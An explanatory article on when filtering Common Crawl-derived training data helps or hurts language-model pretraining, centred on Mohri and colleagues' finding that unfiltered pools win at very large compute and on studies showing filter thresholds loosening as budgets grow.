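# Does more web data always help? When filtering a training corpus should improve a model

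## Web corpora, data filters and unlimited training

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gives a slightly higher probability to each token that comes next in the text. Most of those tokens come from the public web, but developers discard most web text before training. A filter is the rule that keeps or drops each document. The pool is the unfiltered corpus, and the retained fraction is the share of the pool that a filter keeps, which can be as low as one or two per cent in current practice.

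Researchers disagree about whether filtering can produce a better model than any amount of training on the unfiltered pool, or only the same model sooner. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) reported in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that training on the unfiltered pool gives a better model once the model is large enough and the training long enough, though a corpus with enough wrong answers would be an exception.

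### Common Crawl and DCLM-Pool

Most open work on the question starts from Common Crawl, an archive run by a small California nonprofit of the same name. Gil Elbaz founded the nonprofit in 2007, after leaving Google, to give researchers and small companies the kind of crawl data that only large search engines then had. It publishes a new crawl about once a month, free for anyone to download. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's crawl holds 2.14 billion pages, and only 0.7 billion of its addresses were new to the archive. AWS, the Amazon cloud service that hosts the archive, puts the total at over 300 billion pages, which therefore includes many captures of the same page.

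Common Crawl says its archive is neither the entire web nor a representative sample of it, although people often describe it as a copy of the internet. Baack (2024) reports this in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, based on interviews with the organisation's director and its main crawl engineer. A random sample of the archive is therefore a random sample of the pages its crawler collected, not of the web.

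*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) provides a fixed corpus for comparing filters. The corpus, DCLM-Pool, holds the text of every Common Crawl release before 2023, about 240 trillion tokens. In the accompanying testbed, participants try different filters with the same training recipe, on models of 412 million to 7 billion parameters. Nobody outside a few companies could train on the whole corpus even once, so Mohri and colleagues used random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens.

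### How a pipeline thins the crawl

RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon models, shows the usual order of filtering steps. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, began with raw web pages because Common Crawl's plain text contains too many menus and advertisements. They dropped any site on a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, most of them adult or fraudulent, and extracted the main text of the remaining pages. They then scored each page with a language identifier that works from short sequences of characters, and removed pages that scored below 0.65. These steps left 48% of the documents.

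Hand-written rules then removed pages with too many repeated lines or phrases, pages of abnormal length and pages with too many symbols per word, and deleted stray lines such as "3 likes". Other corpora use similar rules. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) reports that C4, an early Google corpus, drops every line that mentions a cookie policy or terms of use. RefinedWeb's rules left 23% of its documents, and deduplication reduced that share to just over a tenth.

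Deduplication has to catch near-copies as well as exact ones, but comparing every pair of pages would take far too long. The common shortcut is MinHash, which reduces each page to a short list of numbers. The probability that two pages match on any given number equals the overlap between their sets of phrases. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 112 numbers in 14 groups of 8, and treated two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers matched in at least one group. This rule detects about 77% of pairs with 75% overlap and about 5% of pairs with 50% overlap.

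The FineWeb team also found that deduplication can lower the quality of a corpus. When they deduplicated all 96 crawls against one another, starting with the newest, they removed up to 90% of the oldest crawls. In the old crawl they examined, the remaining 10% was worse than the data removed, with more advertisements and keyword lists. Good pages recur from crawl to crawl, so removing every repeat left a higher share of bad pages in the old crawls. The team went back to deduplicating each crawl separately, which left 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion.

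The last step, and usually the harshest, is a quality classifier. Developers choose a reference collection of good text, such as Wikipedia, train a small model to tell it apart from random web pages, and keep the pages that score above a threshold. They can set this threshold wherever they like. Baack notes that for Pile-CC, a well-known corpus, the developers set it to get the amount of text they needed.

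Mohri and colleagues ran several of these filters over the same 670-million-token sample of DCLM-Pool, which makes their severity easy to compare.

| Filter | What it drops | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with fewer than two uses of "the", "of", "and" and five other common English words | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Pages with too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
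| English | Pages that a language classifier scores low for English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Everything above, plus similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Everything above, then duplicates and pages that a quality classifier scores low | 2.1% |

Much of the text that filters remove is not junk. *FineWeb2* (2025), a project to build corpora in other languages, started from the documents that FineWeb's English filter had discarded, which made up about 60% of the text from Common Crawl. The stop-word rule uses an English list, so it must also remove a good deal of ordinary writing in other languages. The removed text is therefore a mixture of spam, boilerplate, duplicates and competent Polish or Japanese, and an experiment that adds it all back measures the effect of the whole mixture.

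### History: how filtering became the rule

The belief that web text is unusable without heavy cleaning dates from the first large models. Raffel and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, judged most of Common Crawl's text to be gibberish or boilerplate and wrote the rules that produced C4. In 2020 OpenAI filtered web pages for GPT-3 with a classifier that favoured those resembling books, Wikipedia and links popular on Reddit. Leo Gao, in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), described it as conventional wisdom that more aggressive filtering always improves the data, but showed that very aggressive filtering made a GPT-like model worse on many tasks. The RefinedWeb paper of 2023 rejected the view that models need hand-picked books and articles, but still took it as settled that unfiltered web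 data results in "poorly performing models". In 2024 *Dolma* reported that rule-based filters beat no filter for a model of 1.2 billion parameters, and the DataComp-LM team identified filtering by a trained model as the key to a good corpus. These comparisons all used small models and a fixed amount of training.

### Loss, capacity and the standard scaling law

Researchers measure a model by its loss, which is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token. A lower loss is better. A model that guessed evenly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8. The best model that Mohri and colleagues trained on their smallest pool reached 3.37, which is as uncertain as an even choice among 29 tokens.

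Part of any loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, in units called nats. When a question has a single right answer, the unavoidable part is zero and the KL divergence is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 80% as the capital of France, the KL divergence is 0.22 nats. At 10%, it is 2.3 nats.

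A model's capacity is how many different patterns it can represent at once, and in practice researchers measure it by the number of parameters. An epoch is one full pass over the training data, so a model that trains for ten epochs goes through every document ten times.

The standard scaling law ties these quantities together. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the final losses with one formula:

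L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A/N^a is the loss due to limited capacity. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes B/D^b as the error from a finite dataset. E is the loss that would remain with an infinite model and infinite data. The other four constants, A, B, a and b, come from the fit, and *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) still uses the same five-constant form. *Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) lists Hoffmann's values as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Because the exponents are small, halving the data term takes about twelve times as much text, and halving the capacity term takes nearly eight times as many parameters.

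The law has two gaps that matter for filtering. It assumes a single epoch, so it does not cover a model that trains on the same text repeatedly. It also counts tokens regardless of their content, so a page of spam adds as much to D as a page of a textbook, and any difference in quality has to be captured by the fitted constants.

### The best loss a dataset allows

Mohri and colleagues ask how good a model a dataset could produce if computation were free. In their notation, which reuses two of Hoffmann's letters for other things, D is the dataset itself, M the number of parameters and N the number of training steps. (The letters have these meanings from here on.) A fixed training procedure turns the three into a model, and ℓ is that model's loss on some chosen text. The value of the dataset is then

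L∗(D) = min over M and N of ℓ(train(D, M, N)).

L∗ is the lowest loss across every model size M and every length of training N. If a model starts to memorise its data and its loss rises, the minimum comes from a shorter run. In practice, the researchers raise M and N over several orders of magnitude until the loss stops improving or they run out of computing power, so the measured L∗ can be too high but not too low.

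The text used to compute ℓ is the target distribution, the kind of text on which the model has to do well. Mohri and colleagues average the loss over C4, the educational part of FineWeb and synthetic textbook-like articles. All three are clean, which ought to favour the filters.

Most filter studies test which corpus is best for a fixed amount of training, rather than for unlimited training. The FineWeb team trained models of 1.71 billion parameters on about 28 billion tokens from each version of their data. Their finished corpus has 15 trillion tokens, so each run used about a five-hundredth of that amount. Discarding text does no harm in such short runs, because the model would not have trained on it anyway, and the best filter is the one that leaves pages of the highest average quality.

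When computation is unlimited, discarding text has a real downside. A DCLM-Baseline filter cuts a pool of 670 million tokens to about 14 million. A training run of 100 billion tokens goes through the full pool about 150 times and the filtered version about 7,000 times, long after the model has stopped learning from repetition. As a rough estimate from Hoffmann's law, dividing the data by fifty triples the part of the loss that depends on the amount of data, and the filtered text has to be good enough to make up for that. The ranking of two corpora can therefore change as the training budget grows. The crossing point is the amount of training at which the pool overtakes its filtered version.

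Large developers are nearing the point where this matters. The full DCLM-Baseline corpus has 3.8 trillion tokens, which Mohri and colleagues calculate is already too few to train a one-trillion-parameter model under Hoffmann's recipe.

The unfiltered pool contains every page of the filtered corpus, but this doesn't guarantee that it will produce a better model with unlimited training. It would if training could pick out the useful pages and ignore the others, but the procedure in the definition trains on every document in D with equal weight. Experiments are needed to determine whether a large model learns to keep the bad text from interfering with the good.

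### More of the same, or something else

"More data" can mean more text of the same kind or text of a different kind. The term B/D^b in the scaling law describes only the effect of adding more of the same kind. Mohri and colleagues tested both by enlarging their random sample of Common Crawl and, in separate runs, mixing in either random strings of letters or web pages with their words shuffled. Removing a filter adds text of a different kind, because the text it lets back in differs systematically from the text already there.

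How the training text differs from the target also matters. A driver who learns on empty country roads and then drives in a city meets new situations, but the rules are the same. This is a covariate shift, in which training and target differ in which inputs occur but the right answer to each input stays the same. A driver who learns in France and then drives in Britain faces a conditional shift, in which the right answer to the same input changes, so the driver must now turn left instead of right when entering a roundabout.

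A web corpus full of shopping pages is a covariate shift for a model that will answer questions about history, because nothing in the shopping pages contradicts the history. Documents stating that the capital of France is Copenhagen are a conditional shift. Mohri and colleagues hypothesise that language models are highly resistant to covariate shifts and that only conditional shifts do lasting damage.

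The line between the two depends on what the model can infer from the preceding words. If every page with the false capital opened with a notice that it was satire, a model with enough capacity could learn one answer for satire and another for everything else, because the inputs would differ. Without the notice, the true and false pages are the same up to the last word, so the model can only divide its probability between Paris and Copenhagen.

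## The case for no filter once compute is unlimited

Mohri and colleagues argue that with enough compute, "the best data filter is no data filter". They accept that filtering helps a developer who only has the compute to train on part of the crawl. But they expect that no existing filter will beat raw Common Crawl on L∗, the lowest loss a dataset allows. Their title refers to Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argued that general methods able to use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on knowledge built in by researchers. Filters contain a lot of such knowledge, including the list of stop words and the choice of Wikipedia as a model of good writing.

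They attribute this to capacity. A small model has few parameters, so whatever it learns about spam displaces something it could have learned about ordinary prose. A large model has room for both, and can keep the patterns of spam in parts that do not interfere with the rest. Mohri and colleagues prove a version of this for a very simple linear model. If this explanation is right, the only drawback of the extra pages for a large model is longer training, and the model gains from any useful sentence in them.

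### Five filters against the pool

The main experiment compares the 670-million-token sample of DCLM-Pool with its five filtered versions, which keep between 2.1% and 50.4% of the tokens. Sampling before filtering preserves the full crawl's ratio of unfiltered to filtered text, so the experiment is a small-scale version of the choice a large developer faces.

Mohri and colleagues trained dense transformers, the standard kind of language model in which every parameter is used to process every token. The models had 15 million, 80 million, 330 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each combination of dataset, model size and training length was a separate run, with training lengths doubling up to about 100 billion tokens. Each training step uses 524,288 tokens, so an epoch takes about 1,280 steps on the pool and 27 on the DCLM-Baseline version. For each model they also tuned the weight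 decay, trying values between 0.1 and 0.5. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, which discourages the model from memorising its data. In total, the experiments took more than 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips.

Models with 330 million parameters or more reached a lower loss on the pool than on any of the five filtered versions when trained long enough, and the larger the model, the earlier this happened. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on the pool had the lowest loss, 3.37, and loss was still falling as the models grew. The 15-million-parameter model's loss on the pool was still falling after 100 billion tokens, but Mohri and colleagues see no sign that it would ever drop below the loss on the English, repetition, stop-word or RefinedWeb versions.

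They also ranked the same runs by compute, using the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations (FLOPs) per parameter per training token. The pool was the worst of the six datasets at the smallest budgets and the best at the largest. At every budget, at least two other datasets did better than the one with the repetition filter.

DCLM-Baseline leaves only about as much text as a hundred novels, too little for a model to learn much English from, so it might have lost only because the experiment was small. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more text than the RefinedWeb version has. The pool and the looser filters still reached a lower loss, given a large enough model and enough training. A developer would have to filter nearly 5 billion tokens of crawl to collect those 100 million, seven times as much crawl as the raw pool contains.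 The repeated comparison is the strongest single result in the paper, although it still involves only 100 million filtered tokens.

The experiment does not rule out a better filter, because Mohri and colleagues tested only five published recipes, or parts of them, and say that nobody can search every subset of a corpus. In the closest follow-up so far, *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), Jha, Li and colleagues trained 80-million-parameter models on mixtures of DCLM-Pool and DCLM-Baseline, always for the same total number of tokens. One pass over the raw pool gave a better model than 32 passes over the strictly filtered text, which agrees with Mohri and colleagues. But when they held the number of passes constant, a larger share of filtered text always gave a lower loss. They conclude that an intermediate filter with moderate repetition would probably beat both extremes.

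Their comparison puts the filter at a disadvantage because the filtered run had to make all 32 passes, even if its best model came earlier. Mohri and colleagues instead let each dataset stop at its best training length.

The choice of test texts also matters. C4 and the other two collections are all ordinary English prose, and the datasets rank in the same order on each. Mohri and colleagues also ran three multiple-choice benchmarks, on everyday physics, school science and social situations, and got roughly the same results with much more noise. None of these tests covers code or mathematics. Loss and benchmark scores can also disagree. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that filtering with a quality classifier improves performance on downstream tasks but does not necessarily improve the model's predictions on high-quality text. A filter could therefore do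 worse on Mohri and colleagues' measure and still produce the more useful model.

### Adding junk on purpose

If large models can ignore bad text, they should also tolerate text much worse than anything on the web. Mohri and colleagues tested this by adding two kinds of junk to the 670-million-token pool.

For the first kind, they invented 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and strung them together at random, so the documents contain no information about any language. For the second, they took Common Crawl pages that were not in the sample and shuffled the words within each page. They added as much as eight times the pool's size in shuffled text, at which point only about a tenth of all the documents were intact.

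Adding any amount of shuffled pages or random strings made the 15-million-parameter model worse. At 330 million parameters, shuffled pages helped. After about 11 billion tokens of training, every pool with shuffled pages had a lower loss than the pool alone, except the one with eight times as much junk as pool. That one had not caught up by 100 billion tokens, but its loss was still falling, and Mohri and colleagues expect it to drop below the loss of the pool alone with more training. Random strings harmed small models less than shuffled pages did, and the harm shrank as the models grew. One amount, equal to 20% of the pool, even lowered the loss.

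Mohri and colleagues attribute the difference between random strings and shuffled English to how easily a model can tell each from real text. A fairly small model can recognise a random string from a few letters and treat it separately, but a small model confuses shuffled English with real English because they look alike. Once a model is large enough to tell them apart, the shuffled pages are more useful than the random strings because they still show which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris". The exception is the first word of a document, where nothing yet shows whether the page is shuffled and the model trained with shuffled pages has no advantage.

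The benefit of the random strings is harder to explain, since they contain nothing to learn. Mohri and colleagues suggest that the strings either act as a regulariser, making memorisation harder, or happen to resemble natural text because they have spaces and similar word lengths.

An earlier experiment with pure noise found the same tolerance. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained models of the size of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on 8 billion tokens of web text, to which they added random tokens. The loss on clean text rose by 0.2% when noise made up 5% of the data, and by about 1% when it made up 20%. On text from arXiv and Wikipedia, the models trained with noise did better than the model trained without it.

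Their explanation also depends on separability. They assume that no opening of a real text ever occurs in the noise, and from this they prove that a small enough share of noise doesn't change the best model for clean text. The models' loss on the noise fell very slowly, which fits this explanation and suggests that the models used little capacity to learn the noise.

But noise can do damage that the loss does not reflect. Ru and colleagues used the trained models as a basis for four text-classification tasks. Average accuracy was almost the same without noise (71.2%) as with 20% uniform noise (71.3%). When they instead concentrated the noise in one stretch of the vocabulary, the loss on clean text was lower than with the same amount of uniform noise, but average accuracy fell to 69.8%.

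Neither kind of artificial junk closely resembles the worst of the real web. Search-engine spam, for example, has grammatical sentences in the right order, and a model can't recognise it from its first few letters. The injection tests show that large models can ignore easily recognised text and learn from damaged but informative text. The comparison with real filters is better evidence for ordinary web pages because it uses exactly the pages that developers discard.

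### Crossing points and the projection to 10^30 FLOPs

A sample of 670 million tokens is very small, so Mohri and colleagues tested whether the result held on larger pools. They did this only for RefinedWeb's rules because the runs take a lot of compute. For each pool size and model size, they looked for the crossing point, the shortest training run on the unfiltered pool that beats the best run of any length on the filtered version.

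For the 1-billion-parameter model, the crossing point moved quickly. The first three columns of the table give the results, with the filtered amounts based on the 13% that RefinedWeb's rules keep. The other two columns were calculated from these by multiplication.

| Pool sample | Text left after filtering | Epochs of the pool at the crossing point | Tokens processed | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
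| 670 million tokens | 87 million | about 1 | 0.7 billion | 4 × 10^18 FLOPs |
| 2 billion tokens | 260 million | about 3 | 6 billion | 4 × 10^19 FLOPs |
| 10 billion tokens | 1.3 billion | about 10 | 100 billion | 6 × 10^20 FLOPs |

When the pool is 15 times larger, training on all of it therefore takes about 150 times as much compute to overtake training on the filtered version. A likely reason is that the filtered version grows along with the pool. Hoffmann's recipe calls for about 20 tokens per parameter. A 1-billion-parameter model with only 87 million tokens of clean text is far short of that, so almost any additional text helps it. With 1.3 billion clean tokens, the model gains less from the discarded pages, and it takes more compute before including them beats filtering them out.

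For the 80-million-parameter model, the unfiltered pool overtook the filtered version on the smallest sample but never did on the 10-billion-token sample, where the filter left 16 clean tokens per parameter, close to what Hoffmann recommends. Longer training did not help because the loss started to rise again after about a hundred epochs. So a larger pool does not favour "no filter" unless the model grows too. When it does, the number of epochs needed for the pool to overtake the filtered version falls rapidly.

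To estimate when raw Common Crawl would overtake RefinedWeb at full size, Mohri and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's crossing points as a function of pool size. They picked one point on each curve by assuming 600 training tokens per parameter, a ratio taken from DeepSeek V4, and another by assuming four epochs, because earlier work found that repeated text loses much of its value after that. Each method gives one pair of pool size and compute for each model size, and the pairs lie almost exactly on a straight line on logarithmic axes. Both lines reach 240 trillion tokens, the size of DCLM-Pool, at around 10^30 FLOPs.

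The R² of over 0.99 is less impressive than it looks, because each line passes through at most four points, one for each model size from 80 million parameters upwards. Some of the crossing points are themselves estimates, from runs that ended before the pool had caught up. The measured pools differ by a factor of 15, and the projection extends the line by a further factor of 24,000. The projection is a reasonable guess at the order of magnitude if nothing new happens in between.

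Under the 600-token rule, 10^30 FLOPs is enough to train a model with about 17 trillion parameters for 42 epochs on the whole pool. Under the four-epoch rule, it is enough for a model with about 170 trillion parameters. RefinedWeb's rules would leave about 31 trillion tokens of the pool, which is fewer than two clean tokens per parameter for the first model and about a fifth of a token per parameter for the second. The projection therefore involves a model far too large for the clean text available. By contrast, developers now mostly train fairly small models on a great deal of text so that the models are cheap to run.

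The compute may not be far off. Mohri and colleagues put today's largest pretraining runs at 5 × 10^26 FLOPs, the estimate for xAI's Grok 4, and cite a forecast of 10^29 by 2030. The forecast comes from *AI in 2030* (2025), a report by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power used in AI. Epoch AI expects training compute to keep growing four- to fivefold a year, and the largest models of 2030 to use about a thousand times the compute of the leading models of 2025. At that rate, compute would grow from Grok 4's level to 10^30 FLOPs in about five years.

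Electricity might also allow it. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) estimated that data centres spread across the United States could support runs of 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOPs by the end of the decade. However, Grok 4 was still the largest known run in Epoch AI's September 2026 summary, more than a year after its release. The threshold also applies only to a developer who would use all of that compute to pretrain a single model.

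### Would better training on filtered text change the result?

A better training procedure would lower L∗ for every dataset, but not necessarily by the same amount. Hashimoto had already worked on better procedures with Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025). In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, they fixed a dataset of 200 million tokens of web text and looked for the best model they could train on it, however much compute it took.

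With the usual weight decay of 0.1, Kim and colleagues' models overfitted. As training went on, the models reproduced the training text better but predicted new text worse. Larger models didn't help much, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss was 3.75. Kim and colleagues then tuned the weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of epochs. The best weight decay was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2, over thirty times the usual setting, for models with 600 million or more. After tuning, the loss fell steadily as model size increased, along a curve that levels off at 3.43.

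Ensembles, which average the predictions of separately trained models, gave a further gain. Three models of 300 million parameters each did better than the curve predicts for a single model of infinite size. With unlimited models of unlimited size, the projected loss is 3.17, and the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match it. Without any extrapolation, an ensemble of five models of 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much data.

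If such a recipe were worth five times the data on any corpus, the pool and its filtered version would gain equally, and whichever trained the better model before would still do so. Kim and colleagues found roughly constant gains for datasets of 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, but all of those datasets had the same quality. The case for filtering depends on whether the gain is larger when a model has very little text for its size, and several results suggest that it is.

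The best weight decay in their experiments rose with the number of parameters per token of data. It was 1.6 at 1.5 parameters per token and 3.2 at seven. In Mohri and colleagues' comparison of filters, the 1-billion-parameter model has 1.5 parameters per token of the pool, about 11 per token of the RefinedWeb version and about 70 per token of DCLM-Baseline. Mohri and colleagues did not go above a weight decay of 0.5 on any of these datasets. Their models were probably under-regularised on all of them, and most of all on the filtered ones.

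Strong weight decay can make a large difference when data is limited. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 257-million-parameter model on 100 million tokens of filtered web text. The loss was 3.88 with a weight decay of 0.1, and 3.42 when they used a much larger weight decay and tuned it together with the learning rate and number of epochs. They also found that having less unique text hurts larger models more. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) estimates that a weight decay of 1.0 removes about 70% of the loss due to overfitting on repeated data.

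Stronger regularisation would therefore probably narrow the gap in favour of the filters and move the crossing points later. These studies did not train on the unfiltered pool, so the size of the shift is unknown, but we can estimate a rough upper limit by assuming that the fivefold gain applies only to the filtered text. The gain would then make up for most of the eightfold loss of text under RefinedWeb's rules, and because the remaining text is better, filtering would probably give the better model. The unfiltered pool gets most of the same gain, so the real shift must be much smaller.

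The same experiments are also relevant to why the discarded text helps. If it works mainly as a regulariser, developers can get that benefit more easily by adding noise to the text they already have. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens of RefinedWeb-style text, in some runs for a hundred epochs or more. With ordinary training, the loss reached its lowest value, 4.015, at epoch 16 and then rose steadily. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones, while still training the model to predict the original text, lowered the best loss to 3.841 without any extra documents.

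Their baseline used a weight decay of only 0.033, however. Xu and colleagues tried a similar method, masking random input tokens, on models that already had strong weight decay. It lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model by just 0.03, from 3.347 to 3.317, which they estimate is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique data. The two setups differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that adding noise helps little once the weight decay is right. So if the unfiltered pool still beat well-regularised filtered models, the reason would have to be the information in the discarded pages.

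Synthetic text, written by a model, gives a developer more high-quality tokens. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that its value depends on why the discarded pages help. If the pages are useful for their content, synthetic text would only delay the point at which the unfiltered pool takes the lead. If they are mainly a regulariser, synthetic text may simply be better.

Methods for fixed datasets are still improving quickly. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained 1.8-billion-parameter models on 100 million tokens of FineWeb. They raised and lowered the learning rate in cycles and saved a copy of the model after each cycle. Each new copy learned partly from the predictions of the one before it, and the final prediction is a weighted average over the copies. After 256 epochs, this method's loss was 3.003, compared with 3.048 for an ensemble of eight ordinary models with the same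 total training. After 960 epochs, the method's loss was 2.987. By their measure, a simple baseline would need about 12.9 times as much data to match the final system. Any measured value of L∗ therefore depends on the training methods of its year, including the raw pool's 3.37 and the values for the filtered versions.

Kim and colleagues also answer the objection that nobody would want to run a 17-trillion-parameter model. They used an ensemble of eight models to generate text, then trained a single model one-eighth the ensemble's size on a mixture of that text and the original data. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. A developer could similarly train an oversized model on the whole crawl and use it only to teach a smaller one, but would still need the compute for the large model.

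### Duplicates, sparse models and newer text

The small samples contain hardly any duplicate pages, while the full crawl contains a great many, a difference that Mohri and colleagues mention only briefly. They sampled about one token in 360,000, so a page that occurs a hundred times in DCLM-Pool has about a one-in-3,600 chance of getting into the sample even once. The deduplication steps of RefinedWeb and FineWeb showed how common duplicates are in the full crawl. The pool's 240 trillion tokens are therefore less useful than 240 trillion different tokens would be, which weakens its main advantage.

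Mohri and colleagues do not expect duplicates to change their conclusions, partly because training for several epochs repeats every page anyway. But uneven repetition seems to be worse than repeating everything equally. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues drew 90% of the training tokens from documents that appeared once and 10% from a small set of repeated documents, and varied how often those appeared. The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. For their largest model (344 million parameters), the worst case was around 155 repeats, which left the loss no better than that of a clean run with two-thirds of the compute. For the smallest (34 million), it was about 1,400 repeats. The most harmful number of repeats thus falls as models grow, and documents that recur less often are far more common in a crawl.

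The simple remedy is to remove the copies and keep everything else. Deduplication is a filter, but it discards almost no information, and a developer could deduplicate and still agree with nearly everything Mohri and colleagues argue.

Their use of dense models is a larger gap. Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks of parameters. Jha and colleagues found that small dense models could repeat their data about eight times with little harm, while mixtures of experts with the same number of active parameters began to degrade at four repetitions and were worse than the dense models at 32. The damage depended on the total number of parameters, including those idle for any given token.

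This partly helps the case for the pool, because it makes each new page more valuable than another pass over the old ones. It also undermines one version of the projection, since 42 epochs over the whole pool is far more repetition than these models could handle without extra regularisation. With strong dropout, which switches off random parts of the model during training, mixtures of experts beat dense models even at 64 repetitions, but no method matched training on entirely new text.

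Mohri and colleagues also studied only pretraining. Commercial models are trained further on instructions, conversations and problems with checkable answers, and nobody has shown whether a model pretrained on the raw crawl responds to that training as well as one pretrained on filtered text. They also did not try putting the pages in a chosen order or giving some more weight than others, either of which would let a developer keep the whole pool and still favour its better parts.

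DCLM-Pool ends before 2023 and so contains little text written by AI. Mohri and colleagues expect its share of Common Crawl to rise, and say it is unclear whether this will do harm. Machine-written pages are fluent and grammatical, so a model can't separate them from other text as easily as it can random letters. They may also be inaccurate. In a small check of pages on four school and university subjects, Mohri and colleagues found far more pages that supported the right answers than contradicted them, but all those pages came from the older crawls.

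## The case for filtering at the budgets developers have

The largest known training run used about a two-thousandth of the 10^30 FLOPs at which Mohri and colleagues expect raw Common Crawl to overtake RefinedWeb's filter. At such budgets a developer usually has more text than the model can train on, so every page of spam in the training set takes the place of a better page. Researchers have found that in this situation a good filter can cut the compute a model needs by half or more, and that the best filter becomes looser as the budget grows.

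### The best threshold at each budget

In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues built a filter that they could set to any strictness, to measure how the best threshold moves. They compared questions from the training sets of ten standard benchmarks with a sample of 10 million web pages. A page scored well if it was among the closest matches to at least one question. They then trained a small classifier to predict these scores for the rest of the corpus. Finally, they trained models on the top 3%, 10% and 30% of Nemotron-CC, Nvidia's processed version of Common Crawl, and on all of it.

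They judged the models by benchmark accuracy, because training loss depends on how easy each corpus is to predict. The models had 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 152 billion tokens, without repetition. For each version of the corpus, they fitted a scaling law to estimate the accuracy achievable at any budget with the best balance of model size and training tokens.

Up to about 10^21 FLOPs, enough to train a 4-billion-parameter model on 43 billion tokens, training on the top 3% gave the best model. Around 10^22 FLOPs the best choice was the top 10%, and beyond 10^23 it was the top 30%. That last result is an extrapolation, since the runs used for the fit took at most 6 × 10^21 FLOPs.

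Mizrahi and colleagues summarise the trend with a formula in which the best percentage to keep is 4 × 10^-5 × C^0.25, where C is the training compute in FLOPs. Ten times the compute multiplies the best percentage by 1.8. On their second corpus, a version of RefinedWeb with 24 trillion tokens, the exponent is 0.14 and the factor is only 1.4. The table gives the percentages calculated from their formulas, including one for a model whose size stays fixed while its training gets longer.

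| Training compute (FLOPs) | Nemotron-CC, model grows too | RefinedWeb, model grows too | Nemotron-CC, model fixed at 6.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 10^21 | 7% | 5% | 6% |
| 10^22 | 13% | 7% | 8% |
| 10^23 | 22% | 10% | 11% |
| 10^24 | 40% | 14% | 14% |

If the trends continued, the best share to keep would reach 100% at about 4 × 10^25 FLOPs on Nemotron-CC, less than a tenth of Grok 4's compute, and at about 10^30 FLOPs on RefinedWeb. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than ten thousand even though both corpora come from the same crawl, so neither is a usable forecast. Mizrahi and colleagues chose this type of formula for its simplicity and warn that another might fit better near 100%. Both corpora had also already been cleaned in other ways, so keeping 100% of them means using no quality classifier, which is still very different from training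 on the raw crawl.

Goyal, Maini and colleagues had already argued in 2024, in a paper on models that match images with captions, that the right filter depends on compute. In their experiments, longer runs had to repeat the strictly filtered data, which explains why a looser filter worked better in those runs. Mizrahi and colleagues found the same pattern even when models never repeated a page, so repetition can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that larger models can learn from noisier text, which fits Mohri and colleagues' account of capacity.

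### Model size matters more than training length

Many developers train a fairly small model for much longer than Hoffmann's recipe recommends, and for them the best threshold moves slowly. When Mizrahi and colleagues kept the model at 6.6 billion parameters, the best share of data to keep rose only as the number of training tokens to the power 0.13. The best choice moved from the top 3% to the top 10% as training went on, but it did not reach the top 30% below 10^24 FLOPs. By their formula, reaching 30% would take about 7 quadrillion tokens, roughly thirty times the size of DCLM-Pool.

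The two exponents give a rough estimate of how much each factor matters. When a developer scales up in the recommended proportions, parameters and tokens both grow as the square root of compute, so the best share grows as the number of tokens to the power 0.5. Longer training alone accounts for 0.13 of that exponent. If the two effects multiply, the remaining 0.37, or about three-quarters, comes from the larger model. The results for Mohri and colleagues' 80-million-parameter model are consistent with this estimate, since on the largest sample no amount of extra training let the unfiltered pool catch up.

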